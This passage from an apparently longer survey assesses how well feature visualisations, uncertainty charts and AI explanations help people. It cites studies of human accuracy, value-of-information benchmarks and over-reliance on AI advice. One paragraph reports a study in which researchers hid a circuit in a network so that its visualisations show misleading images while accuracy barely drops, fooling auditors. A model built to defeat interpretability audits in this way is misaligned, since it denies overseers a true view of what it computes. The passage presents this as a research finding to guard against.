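Supporters of feature visualisation could reply that these experiments tested an old method, which was designed for one network and works badly on others. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a replacement called MACO. It relies on the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). On modern networks, the old method makes the finest waves too strong, which fills the pictures with meaningless detail. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over natural photographs and optimises only the phases, which matter more for human recognition.

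To test the new pictures, Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people and randomly assigned them to four groups: the older pictures, MACO pictures, MACO pictures with the unimportant areas faded out, and no pictures. Participants again chose between two partly covered copies of a photograph, for three networks. The analysis excluded 17 people who scored significantly below chance.

Compared with no pictures, MACO pictures multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.5, or by 2.0 in the faded version (both p < 0.0001). Someone who would score 60% without pictures would score 79% with them, or 75% with the faded version. Both versions also helped more than the older pictures, which were not significantly better than no pictures.

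This is good evidence that the method of making the pictures matters, and that the 2021 result doesn't hold for every method. It doesn't answer the main criticism, because the experiment had no arm with photographs. The units were also unusually easy to describe, because they all came from the network's output layer, where each unit stands for a named class such as peacock, broccoli or cowboy boot. Someone who recognises a peacock in the picture can look for the copy in which the peacock is still visible, and the word "peacock" might have helped just as much. Researchers most need pictures for units in the middle of a network, which have no such names. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that photographs were more useful in earlier work, and recommend the pictures as a complement to other methods.

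### What a picture can guarantee

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked when a user can be sure that a synthetic picture is informative. Suppose the optimisation works perfectly and gives the user the images with a unit's highest and lowest activations, along with their values, f_max and f_min. They asked what the user could then predict about f(x), the unit's activation on a new image x.

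A user who always guesses the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, will never be wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min)/2.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error. For every unit there is another possible unit with the same two extreme images and values, on which the user's predictions can be at least that far off. For example, two units could have the same pictures but respond differently to nearly every photograph, if one is barely active except on images very close to its maximum and the other is highly active except on images very close to its minimum.

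Users can't even be sure whether a new image's activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum unless they already know a lot about the function. They can be sure if they know that the activation changes only slowly as the image changes, and how slowly. Knowing that the function is linear is not enough when it has two or more inputs, and an image has thousands.

The proof concerns the worst case. A tool can help on average without any guarantee, as the 82% score shows. Similar reasoning applies to photographs, since nine strongly activating photographs don't determine how a unit responds to all the others. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why photographs did better.

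Another result in the same paper comes closer to an explanation. Geirhos and colleagues made synthetic pictures for the output classes of Inception V1 and compared the activity they produced in the network with the activity from photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, activity from a synthetic cat resembled activity from cat photographs about as much as it resembled activity from photographs of other things. Its similarity to activity from cat photographs rose only in the last third. A synthetic picture can thus activate the right output unit by a route that photographs don't take, and a person who studies it may learn about the wrong route.

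The researchers also showed that someone with access to the network can exploit this difference. They added a small circuit that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic picture being generated. One altered unit responded to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualisation showed a doughnut. They could also make the pictures show the Mona Lisa. Altering every unit in the last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%, so an auditor who checked accuracy alone would hardly notice. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always looking at photographs as well.

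### Results from 2025 and 2026

The pictures have kept getting easier to recognise. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) generates a picture whose pattern of activity inside the network matches that of real images, such as the image patches that activate the unit most, instead of maximising the activation. When a separate AI model named the class shown in pictures made from ResNet-50, a common network, it was right for 67% of the VITAL pictures and 13% of the MACO ones, compared with 69% of real photographs.

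In one study, 58 participants rated VITAL pictures higher than pictures from older methods and described them in words closer to the true class. For units inside the network, they rated how well each picture matched photographs that strongly activated the unit. The photographs were the standard of correctness, so this part of the study could not show that people learn anything from the pictures that they couldn't learn from the photographs.

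*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether generated images add anything to photographs. Its images start from a real photograph instead of noise. The method turns a sparse-autoencoder feature up or down inside the network, then decodes the altered activity into an image, so a viewer can see what changes. An AI judge, GPT-5.6-Terra, had to predict which of two new photographs activated the feature more. The photographs in each pair had similar overall representations in the network but differed sharply in the feature's activation, which makes it harder to succeed by matching the general subject.

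The table gives the judge's accuracy, averaged over two vision networks. The middle column also averages over three collections of bird and car photographs, in which the features tend to be subtle.

| What the judge saw | Birds and cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| A written description of the feature | 60.6% | 72.6% |
| Photographs with high activation | 64.6% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus generated images | 66.1% | 71.9% |
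| Photographs with high and with low activation | 70.6% | 75.2% |
| The same, plus generated images | 72.0% | 75.1% |

Adding generated images raised scores by about one and a half points on birds and cars, but not on ImageNet. Adding photographs with low activation raised them by six points on birds and cars and two on ImageNet. More photographs are therefore the better choice for a researcher deciding what to show next, though generated images help a little with fine distinctions. The study did not test generated images alone, and its AI judge may not use them as a person would. As of late 2026, generated images may add a little to photographs, and the case for them is strongest where several visual properties nearly always occur together.

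### Choosing the units and the test photographs

All these percentages are averages over units and test images that the researchers chose. If they pick the units whose pictures look clearest, the average will be too high for the network as a whole. To check for this, Borowski and colleagues included nine hand-picked units among their 45. People did slightly better on these, but the difference was not significant for either kind of reference image and only just significant when the two were combined (p = 0.035). With nine units, ten people and scores above 90% for photographs, the test had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. People also did better with photographs than with synthetic pictures on the hand-picked units.

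Hand-picking examples remains common, often for practical reasons. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) shows pictures for easily recognisable classes, such as banana and bee, to keep the presentation clear. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a user study that began with 21 people and covered two features, one for tree branches and one for bodies of water, because even those took people 25 minutes on average. Both choices are defensible, but they cannot support a claim about the average unit.

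Researchers who select units at random must still decide which population to sample from. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel randomly chose a layer first and then a unit within it, because many networks have more units in their later layers. Their averages therefore give each layer equal weight. Averaging over all units would give the later layers more weight and could change the result.

The choice of test photographs seems to matter more than the choice of units. In the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues, the strongly activating photograph came from the top 110 of 50,000 and the other from the bottom 20. They chose these extremes to measure the best performance people could reach, and warned that scores might be lower with less extreme images. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel later tested this on two of their networks, taking the test photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile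 of activation and keeping the reference images the same. With photographs as references, accuracy dropped steeply after even the smallest of these changes, while with synthetic pictures it fell almost to chance when the test became harder. The units that were easiest in the original task were not reliably the easiest in the harder ones.

A score of 80% or 90% on extreme images is therefore weak evidence that people understand what a unit does on the photographs in between, which are nearly all of them. A badly chosen test can also hide a benefit. In a pilot by Fel and colleagues, people without any pictures got 83% right, because one of the two patches often covered only background, which made the answer obvious. That left little room for pictures to help, so the researchers moved that patch onto another object, or another part of the same one, before the main study.

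Better sampling is expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, for one network and one level of difficulty. An AI judge like the one Gu and colleagues used could cover far more units, but researchers would first have to check whether aids that help the judge also help people.

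## Charts: how much a display could improve a decision

In some tests, no tool could help much, as Fel and colleagues found in their pilot. Researchers who study charts of uncertain data, such as a forecast that shows a range of possible temperatures, can calculate how much a chart could improve decisions. Suppose people decide correctly 78% of the time with one chart and 80% with another. That two-point difference is small if ideal use of a chart would add fifty points to what people could achieve without it, but large if it would add only four.

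### A scale for decisions

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, take their scale from decision theory. They describe a decision by five elements:

- The state, θ, is the fact the person doesn't know, such as whether there will be frost tonight.
- The action, a, is what the person chooses to do.
- The payoff, S(a, θ), is the score for that action in that state.
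- The prior, p(θ), is how likely each state is before the person looks at the display.
- The signal, v, is what the display shows.

They then imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows the prior, knows how often each signal goes with each state, and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The rational baseline is this decision-maker's expected payoff without the display:

baseline = max over a of E[S(a, θ)].

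(The baselines in earlier sections were arms of an experiment, while this one is a calculated score.) The rational benchmark is the expected payoff with the display, when the decision-maker can choose a different action for each signal:

benchmark = E[max over a of E(S(a, θ) | v)].

The value of information is the benchmark minus the baseline.

For example, suppose frost comes on 30% of nights, and a forecast display warns of it on 80% of frosty nights and 10% of the others. Each evening a gardener predicts frost or no frost, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Out of 100 nights, we'd expect:

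| | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 24 | 7 |
| No warning | 6 | 63 |

Without the display, the best policy is to say "no frost" every night, which is right 70% of the time. With it, the best policy is to follow the warnings, which is right on 24 + 63 = 87 nights out of 100. The value of information is 0.87 − 0.70 = 0.17.

If people score 78% with one chart of this forecast and 80% with another, the difference of 2 percentage points is about 12% of the 17-point value of information. People obtain 47% of that value with the first chart and 59% with the second. Both charts leave much of the value unused, so a designer would gain more by improving either one than by choosing between them.

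A display's average effect on real people can exceed the value of information, because without the display they may do worse than the baseline. Someone who says "frost" on a random 30% of nights is right only 58% of the time. If a display raised that person's score to 70%, the improvement would be real, but the person might have learned only that frost is uncommon. Only scores above 70% show that people are getting information from the warnings.

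The value of information also depends on the payoff. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, someone decides whether to salt a car park, and loses 100 points if it freezes unsalted and 10 points for salting it needlessly. With those payoffs and the frost display above, the ideal decision-maker without the display would salt every night and lose 7 points a night on average. Salting only after a warning would reduce the average loss to 6.7 points, so the value of information is 0.3 points, while a perfect forecast would save all 7. The display therefore provides only about 4% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, compared with 57% for the gardener who is guessing.

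Researchers can do these calculations before they recruit anyone. In Wu and colleagues' version of the salting task, the predicted temperature is always 5°C, and only the uncertainty varies from night to night. A chart that shows just the prediction therefore can't improve decisions, but adding the uncertainty can raise the score by 2.27 points a night. If participants were paid a dollar per decision, plus or minus a cent per point, ideal use of the better chart would earn them only about two cents more per decision than ignoring it, so they might reasonably not bother to look at it.

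### Catching a bus

One experiment that Wu and colleagues re-analysed, from *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018), tested how people decide when to leave for a bus. The researchers recruited 408 people online and randomly assigned each to one of ten displays. The control display gave a single predicted arrival time. Three others added a sentence, such as one giving an 85% chance that the bus would arrive at a certain time or later. The other six were charts. One of these, the quantile dotplot, shows equally likely arrival times as dots, so with 50 dots a rider can estimate the chance of missing the bus by counting the dots before a given minute.

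Each person made 40 decisions about when to reach the bus stop, in one of three scenarios. In the brunch scenario, people earned 8 coins for every minute of television at home and 14 for every minute with their friends, and lost 14 for every minute of waiting at the stop. The coins became a cash bonus. After each decision, a simulation determined when the bus came, and people saw how they had done.

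Fernandes and colleagues scored each decision by dividing its expected payoff by the highest possible expected payoff, so luck in when the bus arrived did not affect the score. With the 50-dot chart, people reached 97% of the optimum, 5 percentage points more than the control group (95% interval: 2 to 8). Their decisions were also more consistent. The researchers concluded that quantile dotplots and cumulative probability curves gave the best decisions.

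Wu and colleagues calculated what a person could earn by ignoring the display and always reaching the stop at the same, well-chosen minute.

| Scenario | Payoff from ideal use of the display, in coins | Value of information, in coins | Payoff from ignoring the display, as a share of the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunch | 1,172 | 93 | 92.1% |
| Festival | 852 | 85 | 90.1% |
| Museum | 1,919 | 69 | 96.4% |

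The 97% figure looks much less impressive given that people could earn between 90% and 96% of the optimum without looking at the display. But the 5-point advantage over the control group looks larger when measured against the value of information. In the brunch scenario, that value is only about 8% of the optimum, so a 5-point gain would be more than half of it.

Participants also had little incentive to use the displays. Wu and colleagues calculated that ideal use of a chart would raise a participant's total pay by 2% to 7%, depending on the scenario.

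The re-analysis changed the ranking too. When Wu and colleagues estimated the average payoff for each scenario separately, a text display came first in all three. The 50-dot chart came fourth out of ten in two scenarios and eighth in the other. The sentence with the 85% chance, which had the lowest average in the original ranking, came first in the museum scenario.

This new ranking is also uncertain. Wu and colleagues used a different statistical model and averaged over all 40 decisions, whereas the original ranking was for the last decision only. They also could not reproduce the original payoffs exactly, and report only that theirs came within 100 coins. That is more than the value of information in any of the scenarios, so a discrepancy that large could easily reorder the displays. The calculation of what people could earn by ignoring the display is more informative, because it depends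 on the design of the experiment and not on a model of how people behaved.

### Reading a chart and choosing well

People can do badly with a chart because they missed its information, or because they got the information and then chose poorly. Suppose two gardeners use the frost display and state the chance of frost each night. The first says 30% every night, and the second says 90% after a warning and 60% otherwise. If each predicts frost whenever the stated chance is above 50%, the first always predicts no frost and is right 70% of the time, while the second always predicts frost and is right 30% of the time.

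The second gardener has nonetheless learned more from the display. Frost followed on 77% of the nights when this gardener said 90%, and on 9% of the nights when the gardener said 60%. Someone who kept a record could use those frequencies in place of the stated chances and be right 87% of the time. The first gardener gives the same answer every night, so no such correction could raise the score above 70%.

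Wu and colleagues call the score after this correction the calibrated score, and use it to divide the shortfall into two parts:

belief loss = (benchmark − calibrated score) / value of information,

optimisation loss = (calibrated score − actual score) / value of information.

Belief loss measures the failure to tell different signals apart, and optimisation loss measures the failure to make good use of the signals one can tell apart. The first gardener has a belief loss of 100% and no optimisation loss, while the second has no belief loss and a very large optimisation loss.

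In the bus experiment, people's choices reflected more than 60% of the available information with nearly every display, and more than 80% in the brunch scenario. Wu and colleagues conclude that poor choices were a larger problem than poor reading. This suggests a clearer chart might help riders less than advice on when to leave. But the researchers never told participants how often each kind of forecast would appear, and any loss from not knowing this also counts as optimisation loss.

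The method also bears on a puzzling result in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020). In this experiment, 622 people saw charts of a fantasy sports team's predicted scores with and without a new player. They decided whether to pay $1 million of play money for the player in the hope of winning a $3.17 million prize. They also estimated how many times out of 100 the team would score more with the player than without. Quantile dotplots gave the most accurate estimates, but other charts gave the least biased decisions. Kale and colleagues warned that reading a chart accurately may not lead to good decisions, and suggested that people might use different mental shortcuts for estimating and deciding.

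Wu and colleagues converted each estimate into the hiring decision it implied. These implied decisions earned less than the ones people actually made, but calibration raised their score considerably. People had evidently taken in more from the charts than their raw estimates suggested, and their actual decisions were close to the best possible with that information. Wu and colleagues suspect the wording of the question explains the difference. It asked whether the team would outscore a version of itself without the player, but the prize depended on the team scoring at least 100 points, which is also easier to read from the charts. This explanation is simpler than the one Kale and colleagues proposed, but doesn't rule it out.

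Yes-or-no decisions provide little information about where the loss arises, because people with quite different beliefs can make the same choice. When scores on such a decision are above the baseline, calibration cannot improve them, so the method counts the whole shortfall as belief loss. Also asking people for probabilities gives a much better estimate.

### Decisions without a stated payoff

Few real decisions come with a table of payoffs. One rider may hate waiting in the rain, while another may care more about being on time. Fernandes and colleagues based their coin values on a survey of ten regular bus riders, and they acknowledge that real priorities vary between riders and with the situation.

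Hullman, Kale and Hartline, who extend the framework to explanations of AI advice, reply in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024) that leaving out the payoff does not bring people's real goals into the laboratory, because participants have to guess what the researchers want, and they guess differently. If the researchers haven't said how bad it is to get wet, they can't call it a mistake to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 20%. They can still randomise people to two displays and find that one leads to more correct answers, but they can't conclude that people decided badly. Hullman and colleagues checked 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants in even one arm enough information to work out the best choice.

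Some critics also worry that a single explicit goal narrows people's behaviour harmfully. Hullman and colleagues answer that the varied behaviour a badly explained task produces doesn't represent people's real values either. Researchers who want to know those values can study them first, then give new participants payoffs based on them.

This is a good defence of stating a payoff in an experiment, but the stated payoff may not resemble the one users have in real life. In the frost example, changing the payoff made a useful display almost worthless. A researcher who is unsure of users' goals should therefore calculate the value of information under several plausible payoffs. The bus experiment used three, and in the re-analysis the ranking of the displays depended on the payoff.

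People don't reason like the ideal decision-maker, and Wu and colleagues don't assume that they do. They use the ideal only as a benchmark, but it can give strange results. Each forecast in the bus experiment had a different average arrival time, so an ideal decision-maker who saw only that number could identify the forecast and recover all the uncertainty around it. By this standard, the control display was as informative as the charts, although no real rider could have used it that way.

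### Exploration and the counting of insights

People often use visualisations to explore data before they have a question, let alone a payoff. Researchers in an older tradition therefore judge visualisations by what users discover. Saraiya, North and Duca argued in *An Insight-Based Methodology for Evaluating Bioinformatics Visualizations* (2005) that researchers need tasks they can score, so the tasks they set in advance are too simple to represent real analysis. They gave each of 30 people with biology degrees one of five visualisation tools and one of three gene-activity datasets. Participants explored the data for as long as they liked while thinking aloud. Saraiya and colleagues counted every distinct observation about the data as an insight, and a biologist rated each one's importance from 1 to 5.

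This approach revealed things that a fixed task could have missed. Given suitable data, the tool GeneSpring had the features to answer all 31 of the questions participants had listed beforehand, while Spotfire had the features to answer 27. Yet GeneSpring users gained significantly less insight, weighted by importance, than Spotfire users. Many GeneSpring users had spent their time learning the tool. A few participants also came up with new biological hypotheses, which no researcher could have written into a task.

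However, the experiment had only two people for each combination of tool and data set. It also had no group working without a visualisation tool, so it could rank the tools but not estimate how much any of them added. Users' sense of their progress was also unreliable. With Spotfire and GeneSpring, people felt they were still learning after they had stopped reporting new insights.

*A Heuristic Approach to Value-Driven Evaluation of Visualizations*, by Wall, Agnihotri and colleagues, starts from a broader account of value that includes the insights a visualisation provides, the time it saves and the confidence it inspires. That account offered no way to measure value, so Wall and colleagues turned it into heuristics for assessing a visualisation. These assessments can cover more than a single payoff does, but they don't measure whether people get better results with the visualisation than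 without it.

A larger problem with counting insights is that many may be false. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues had people explore artificial data with known patterns. More than 60% of the insights people reported were wrong. Someone who looks at enough charts will find patterns due only to chance, so a tool that speeds up charting could raise the number of insights mainly by adding false ones.

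Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Odds and Insights*, point out that the participants in that experiment had no reason to be cautious. Nobody had told them how harmful a false insight would be, and a high error rate might be acceptable if a true discovery were valuable enough. The displays also didn't show uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues therefore gave participants a task that resembles exploration and paid them according to how well they chose. Participants saw 12, 16 or 20 charts at once, each showing the profits of 20 of the 200 stores in one region, and selected the regions they thought were profitable on average.

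The researchers compared people's performance with that of two statistical procedures. One tested each region separately, and the other, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, made the tests stricter to limit the share of false discoveries. People who saw charts of the uncertainty did better on average than the first procedure but worse than the second. People who saw only the individual stores did worse than both.

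Researchers can therefore assign a payoff to at least one part of exploration, deciding which of many apparent patterns to believe. But Sarma and colleagues chose the charts and the question, so their experiment could not test whether a display helps people find a question worth asking. Counting insights remains a more direct way to study that, provided researchers check whether the insights are true and include an arm without the tool.

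## Product reviews: adding explanations to an AI's advice

Designers often put an explanation beside an AI's advice, hoping it will make people more likely to accept correct advice and question wrong advice. Researchers call it over-reliance when someone follows wrong advice and under-reliance when someone rejects correct advice.

If the AI in an experiment is far more accurate than the participants, anything that persuades them to agree with it will raise their scores, even if they can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Such an experiment can easily hide over-reliance. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed eight earlier studies of explanations, including the ones on house prices and photographs of meals. In all eight, the AI alone did better than people who had its advice and explanations. Bansal and colleagues therefore wanted a fairer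 test, with an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. This leaves room for synergy, the combined performance of person and AI minus that of whichever does better alone.

### An AI no better than its users

In two of the three tasks, people decided whether a review was positive or negative. One task used beer reviews and the other used Amazon book reviews. The third task used logic questions from the American Law School Admission Test (LSAT), with four options each. The researchers measured people's unaided accuracy in a pilot, then picked items on which the AI was about as accurate.

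| Task | Items | People alone (pilot) | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 50 | 87% | 84% |
| Book reviews | 50 | 85% | 84% |
| LSAT questions | 20 | 67% | 65% |

One group worked alone. The baseline group saw the AI's answer and a confidence score, such as 63%. The other groups saw both of these and an explanation as well. For the reviews there were four kinds:

- highlights on the words that counted most towards the AI's answer;
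- highlights for both possible answers, in two colours;
- adaptive highlights, which showed both sides only when the AI's confidence was low;
- adaptive highlights in which one of the researchers, instead of a program, had chosen the phrases.

No program could produce sensible explanations for the LSAT questions, so the researchers wrote short arguments. They condensed the arguments for right answers from an exam-preparation book and invented arguments of similar tone and length for the wrong ones.

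The experiment recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 in each arm passed the quality checks. Participants learned the right answer after every item. For the reviews, they earned an extra bonus for getting more than 90% right, a score nobody could reach by copying the AI, which was 84% accurate.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, somewhat less often than in the pilot. People with the AI's answers and confidence scores were right 89% of the time, a synergy of 5 points. When highlights for the AI's answer were added, accuracy was 88% (p = 0.24). There was also synergy on the other two tasks, and no kind of explanation was significantly better than the confidence score on any of the three. Accuracy was no higher with phrases chosen by a person than with phrases chosen by a program.

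The beer result is fairly precise. The spread of scores Bansal and colleagues report implies a margin of error of about 1.5 points on the difference between 88% and 89%, so the highlights probably added half a point at most. This estimate applies to these 50 reviews and to paid online workers. The researchers note that experts making high-stakes decisions might respond differently. They measured only accuracy, though some people said the highlights helped them read faster.

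The confidence score was a hard baseline to beat. In each collection the AI got eight reviews wrong, and seven of those were among the 25 on which it was least confident. Suppose someone accepted all the advice on the 25 more confident reviews and judged the rest alone, with 82% accuracy. They would get 24 right in the first half and about 20.5 in the second, which makes 89% overall, the same as people actually scored. (This is rough, because the reviews that confused the AI may be harder for people too.)

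On the beer reviews, 70% of people who were shown the hand-picked phrases as explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence scores. The people who saw the phrases were no more accurate, though.

### Agreeing with right and wrong advice

Highlights for the AI's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. The AI was right on 42 beer reviews and wrong on 8, so a change of one percentage point in accuracy on the 42 affects total accuracy about as much as a change of five points on the 8. Since total accuracy did not rise, any gain on the 42 must have come with a loss on the 8 at least five times as large, in percentage points.

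The books were an exception, as highlights for the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to people, so they learned to discount the AI's advice. In a sample of comments, 30% of participants on the book task said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% on beer and 11% on the LSAT questions. But the AI made only eight mistakes in each collection, so one or two unusual reviews could also produce such a difference.

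The researchers designed the adaptive highlights to reduce over-reliance, and people did agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low. But the AI was right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews, so doubting it more helps only people who can tell which seven it got wrong.

### Spotting fake hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) found a clear benefit from explanations. Participants judged whether reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine or deceptive. Half were genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and the other half were deceptive reviews that paid online workers had written about the same set of hotels.

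The AI was a linear model that gives each word a weight. Its heatmap shaded the ten words with the largest weights in the review, with darker shading for larger weights. Another explanation showed the two most similar reviews from the training data, one genuine and one deceptive. In each arm, 80 people judged 20 reviews each.

| What people saw besides the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
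| The AI's verdict | 61.9% |
| The verdict and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The verdict and a heatmap | 72.5% |
| The verdict and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| (The AI alone) | 87.0% |

Adding the heatmap to the AI's verdict raised scores by more than ten points. A simpler aid, one sentence about the AI's accuracy, raised them slightly more. Every group still did much worse than the AI.

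It also did little to help people tell good advice from bad. People with the heatmap followed the AI on 78.7% of reviews. If they had chosen those reviews without any regard to whether the AI was right, they would have scored

0.787 × 87% + 0.213 × 13% = 71.2%.

They actually scored 72.5%. The two averages imply that they followed the AI on about 79% of the reviews it got right and 74% of those it got wrong. Lai and Tan report that in every arm people followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant with the real heatmap.

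These participants could hardly do better than a coin flip by themselves, so following the AI on three quarters of its mistakes is less bad than it sounds. Someone who always followed the AI would score 87%, with an over-reliance rate of 100%. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, therefore separate two ways of judging reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate when the person accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate when the person accepts advice from an AI they should expect to do better than they would alone. Fok and Weld prefer the second because people can't know the outcome when they decide.

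### Why an ideal user would need no explanation

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) re-analysed both experiments using the decision theory that Guo and Hullman had earlier helped to apply to charts. Their first result seems to imply that explanations cannot help at all.

Let s be the truth about a case, x the input (here the text of a review), ŷ the AI's prediction and z the explanation. A program computes z from x and ŷ, so anyone who has those two could in principle work out z for themselves. Seeing it rules nothing out:

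p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ).

An ideal decision-maker therefore holds the same beliefs with the explanation as without it, takes the same action and can expect the same score. If R(·) is the score an ideal decision-maker can expect from the information in brackets, then

R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ).

The same argument applies to the AI's prediction. When the person has all the information the model uses, R(x, ŷ) = R(x), so the prediction doesn't help an ideal decision-maker.

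Readers skim, miss the disappointed last line of a cheerful review, and don't know which words are common in fake reviews. If an explanation helps, it must be making up for a shortfall like these. Guo and colleagues describe users who fail to extract all the information in the input, and who may find highlights easier to use than the full text. Others have the information but choose badly, and an explanation might help them estimate whether the AI is right. A user who knows nothing about the task or the AI can't judge a heatmap and needs direct information, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. This fits the hotel experiment, where unaided people performed close to chance and a plain statement of the AI's accuracy gave the best result.

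### Three values of an explanation

To find out how much an explanation could help and how much it does help, Guo and colleagues define three quantities.

- The theoretic value is R(x) − R(∅), the value of information of the input, where R(∅) is the best expected score without seeing the input. It is the same for every explanation of a given task.
- The human-complementary value is R(x) − R(a), where a is the decision people make without the explanation. R(a) is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees only that decision. The difference is the information people have not yet used.
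- The behavioural value is the average score of real people with the explanation minus their average score without it. This is the average effect that a randomised experiment estimates, and it can be negative.

Suppose half of all reviews are fake, an ideal reader could classify 90% of reviews correctly, and people without explanations classify 62% correctly, mistaking fake reviews for real ones as often as the reverse. The theoretic value is then 40 percentage points and the human-complementary value is 28. If a heatmap raises people's accuracy by 10 points, that gain is a quarter of the theoretic value and a little over a third of the human-complementary value.

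The human-complementary value can be split further into the part that the explanation itself conveys, R(a, z) − R(a), and the information that people would still have to get from the text. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses this idea to design explanations. It proposes ILIV-SHAP, a feature attribution method that scores each input by its contribution to what the prediction adds to the person's own decision, rather than by its contribution to the prediction, as ordinary attribution does.

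The next table gives the behavioural values from the re-analysis. Each is a difference in accuracy, so 0.10 means ten percentage points. The baseline for the hotel reviews is the AI's verdict, and the baseline for the others is its verdict with a confidence score.

| Task | Explanation | Behavioural value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| | Similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
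| | Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Book reviews | Highlights for the AI's answer | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| | Highlights for both answers | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| | Adaptive | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| | Adaptive, phrases chosen by a person | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Beer reviews | Highlights for the AI's answer | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| | Highlights for both answers | −0.02 | −0.03 to −0.01 |
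| | Adaptive | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| | Adaptive, phrases chosen by a person | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |

The explanations all helped on the hotel reviews but made little difference on the product reviews. The clearest effect on the product reviews was a small harm from highlighting both sides of a beer review.

Guo and colleagues attribute the contrast to how well people could already do the tasks without explanations. On the hotel reviews, people's decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value. The real heatmap and the similar reviews themselves conveyed between 26% and 39% of the information people were missing. On the product reviews, the explanations conveyed almost no information that people's own decisions lacked, except for the highlights for the AI's answer on books. A researcher could have learned this from a pilot without explanations and dropped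 the task before paying for the full experiment.

The account is plausible, but Guo and colleagues fitted it to only two experiments, whose results they already knew. Their estimates of R(x) could also change if they grouped the reviews differently. Each review appears only once in the data, so an ideal decision-maker who had memorised the labels would never be wrong. To avoid this, they treated each group of similar reviews as a single signal.

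The two experiments also differed in ways unrelated to the explanations. Bansal and colleagues' baseline group saw a confidence score on every item and learned the right answer each time, so they could work out how reliable the AI was. Lai and Tan's baseline group saw only the AI's verdict and were given correct answers for just three practice reviews. They had more reason to doubt the AI, which left more room for an explanation to increase their trust.

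### Random highlights

Lai and Tan made the random heatmap by highlighting the same number of words as in the real one, chosen at random. These highlights contain no information about the AI's reasons or whether the review is genuine, yet they improved accuracy by 0.07, about 70% of the improvement from the real heatmap.

Most of the heatmap's benefit therefore probably came from highlighting words at all, not from the choice of words. Highlights might make the AI look as if it has reasons, so people follow it more often, which would raise their scores because the AI is right 87% of the time. They might also make people read more carefully, but careful reading is unlikely to add seven points on a task where unaided people score 51%.

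The choice of which words to highlight may have had some effect. People followed the AI on 78.7% of reviews with the real heatmap and 73.4% with the random one (p < 0.001). Accuracy was three points higher with the real heatmap, but the intervals overlapped. Lai and Tan interpret the extra trust as a sign that people found useful information in the highlighted words. But people might follow the AI more often because its highlights look sensible, without being any better at noticing its mistakes.

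Another of Lai and Tan's tests supports the idea that people respond to the mere presence of supporting detail. Telling participants that the AI was about 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing, made them follow it more than telling them nothing about its accuracy. The effect mostly disappeared when participants were also told that this meant 5 correct answers out of 10.

Without the random arm, a ten-point gain over unexplained advice would have looked like strong evidence that people were using the AI's reasons. The empty explanations in the Social Security experiment served the same purpose but brought no gain, perhaps because they were not on the screen during the test. A gain from persuasion lasts only while the AI is more accurate than its users. If the fake reviews changed and the AI became less accurate than the people it advised, the same highlights would make their decisions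 worse.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld propose, as a general rule, that explanations produce synergy to the extent that they let the user verify the AI's answer. Their main example is a maze. Finding out whether any path leads to the exit may take a long search, but if the AI draws a path, the user can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in mathematics are like this, with solutions that are slow to find but quick to check.

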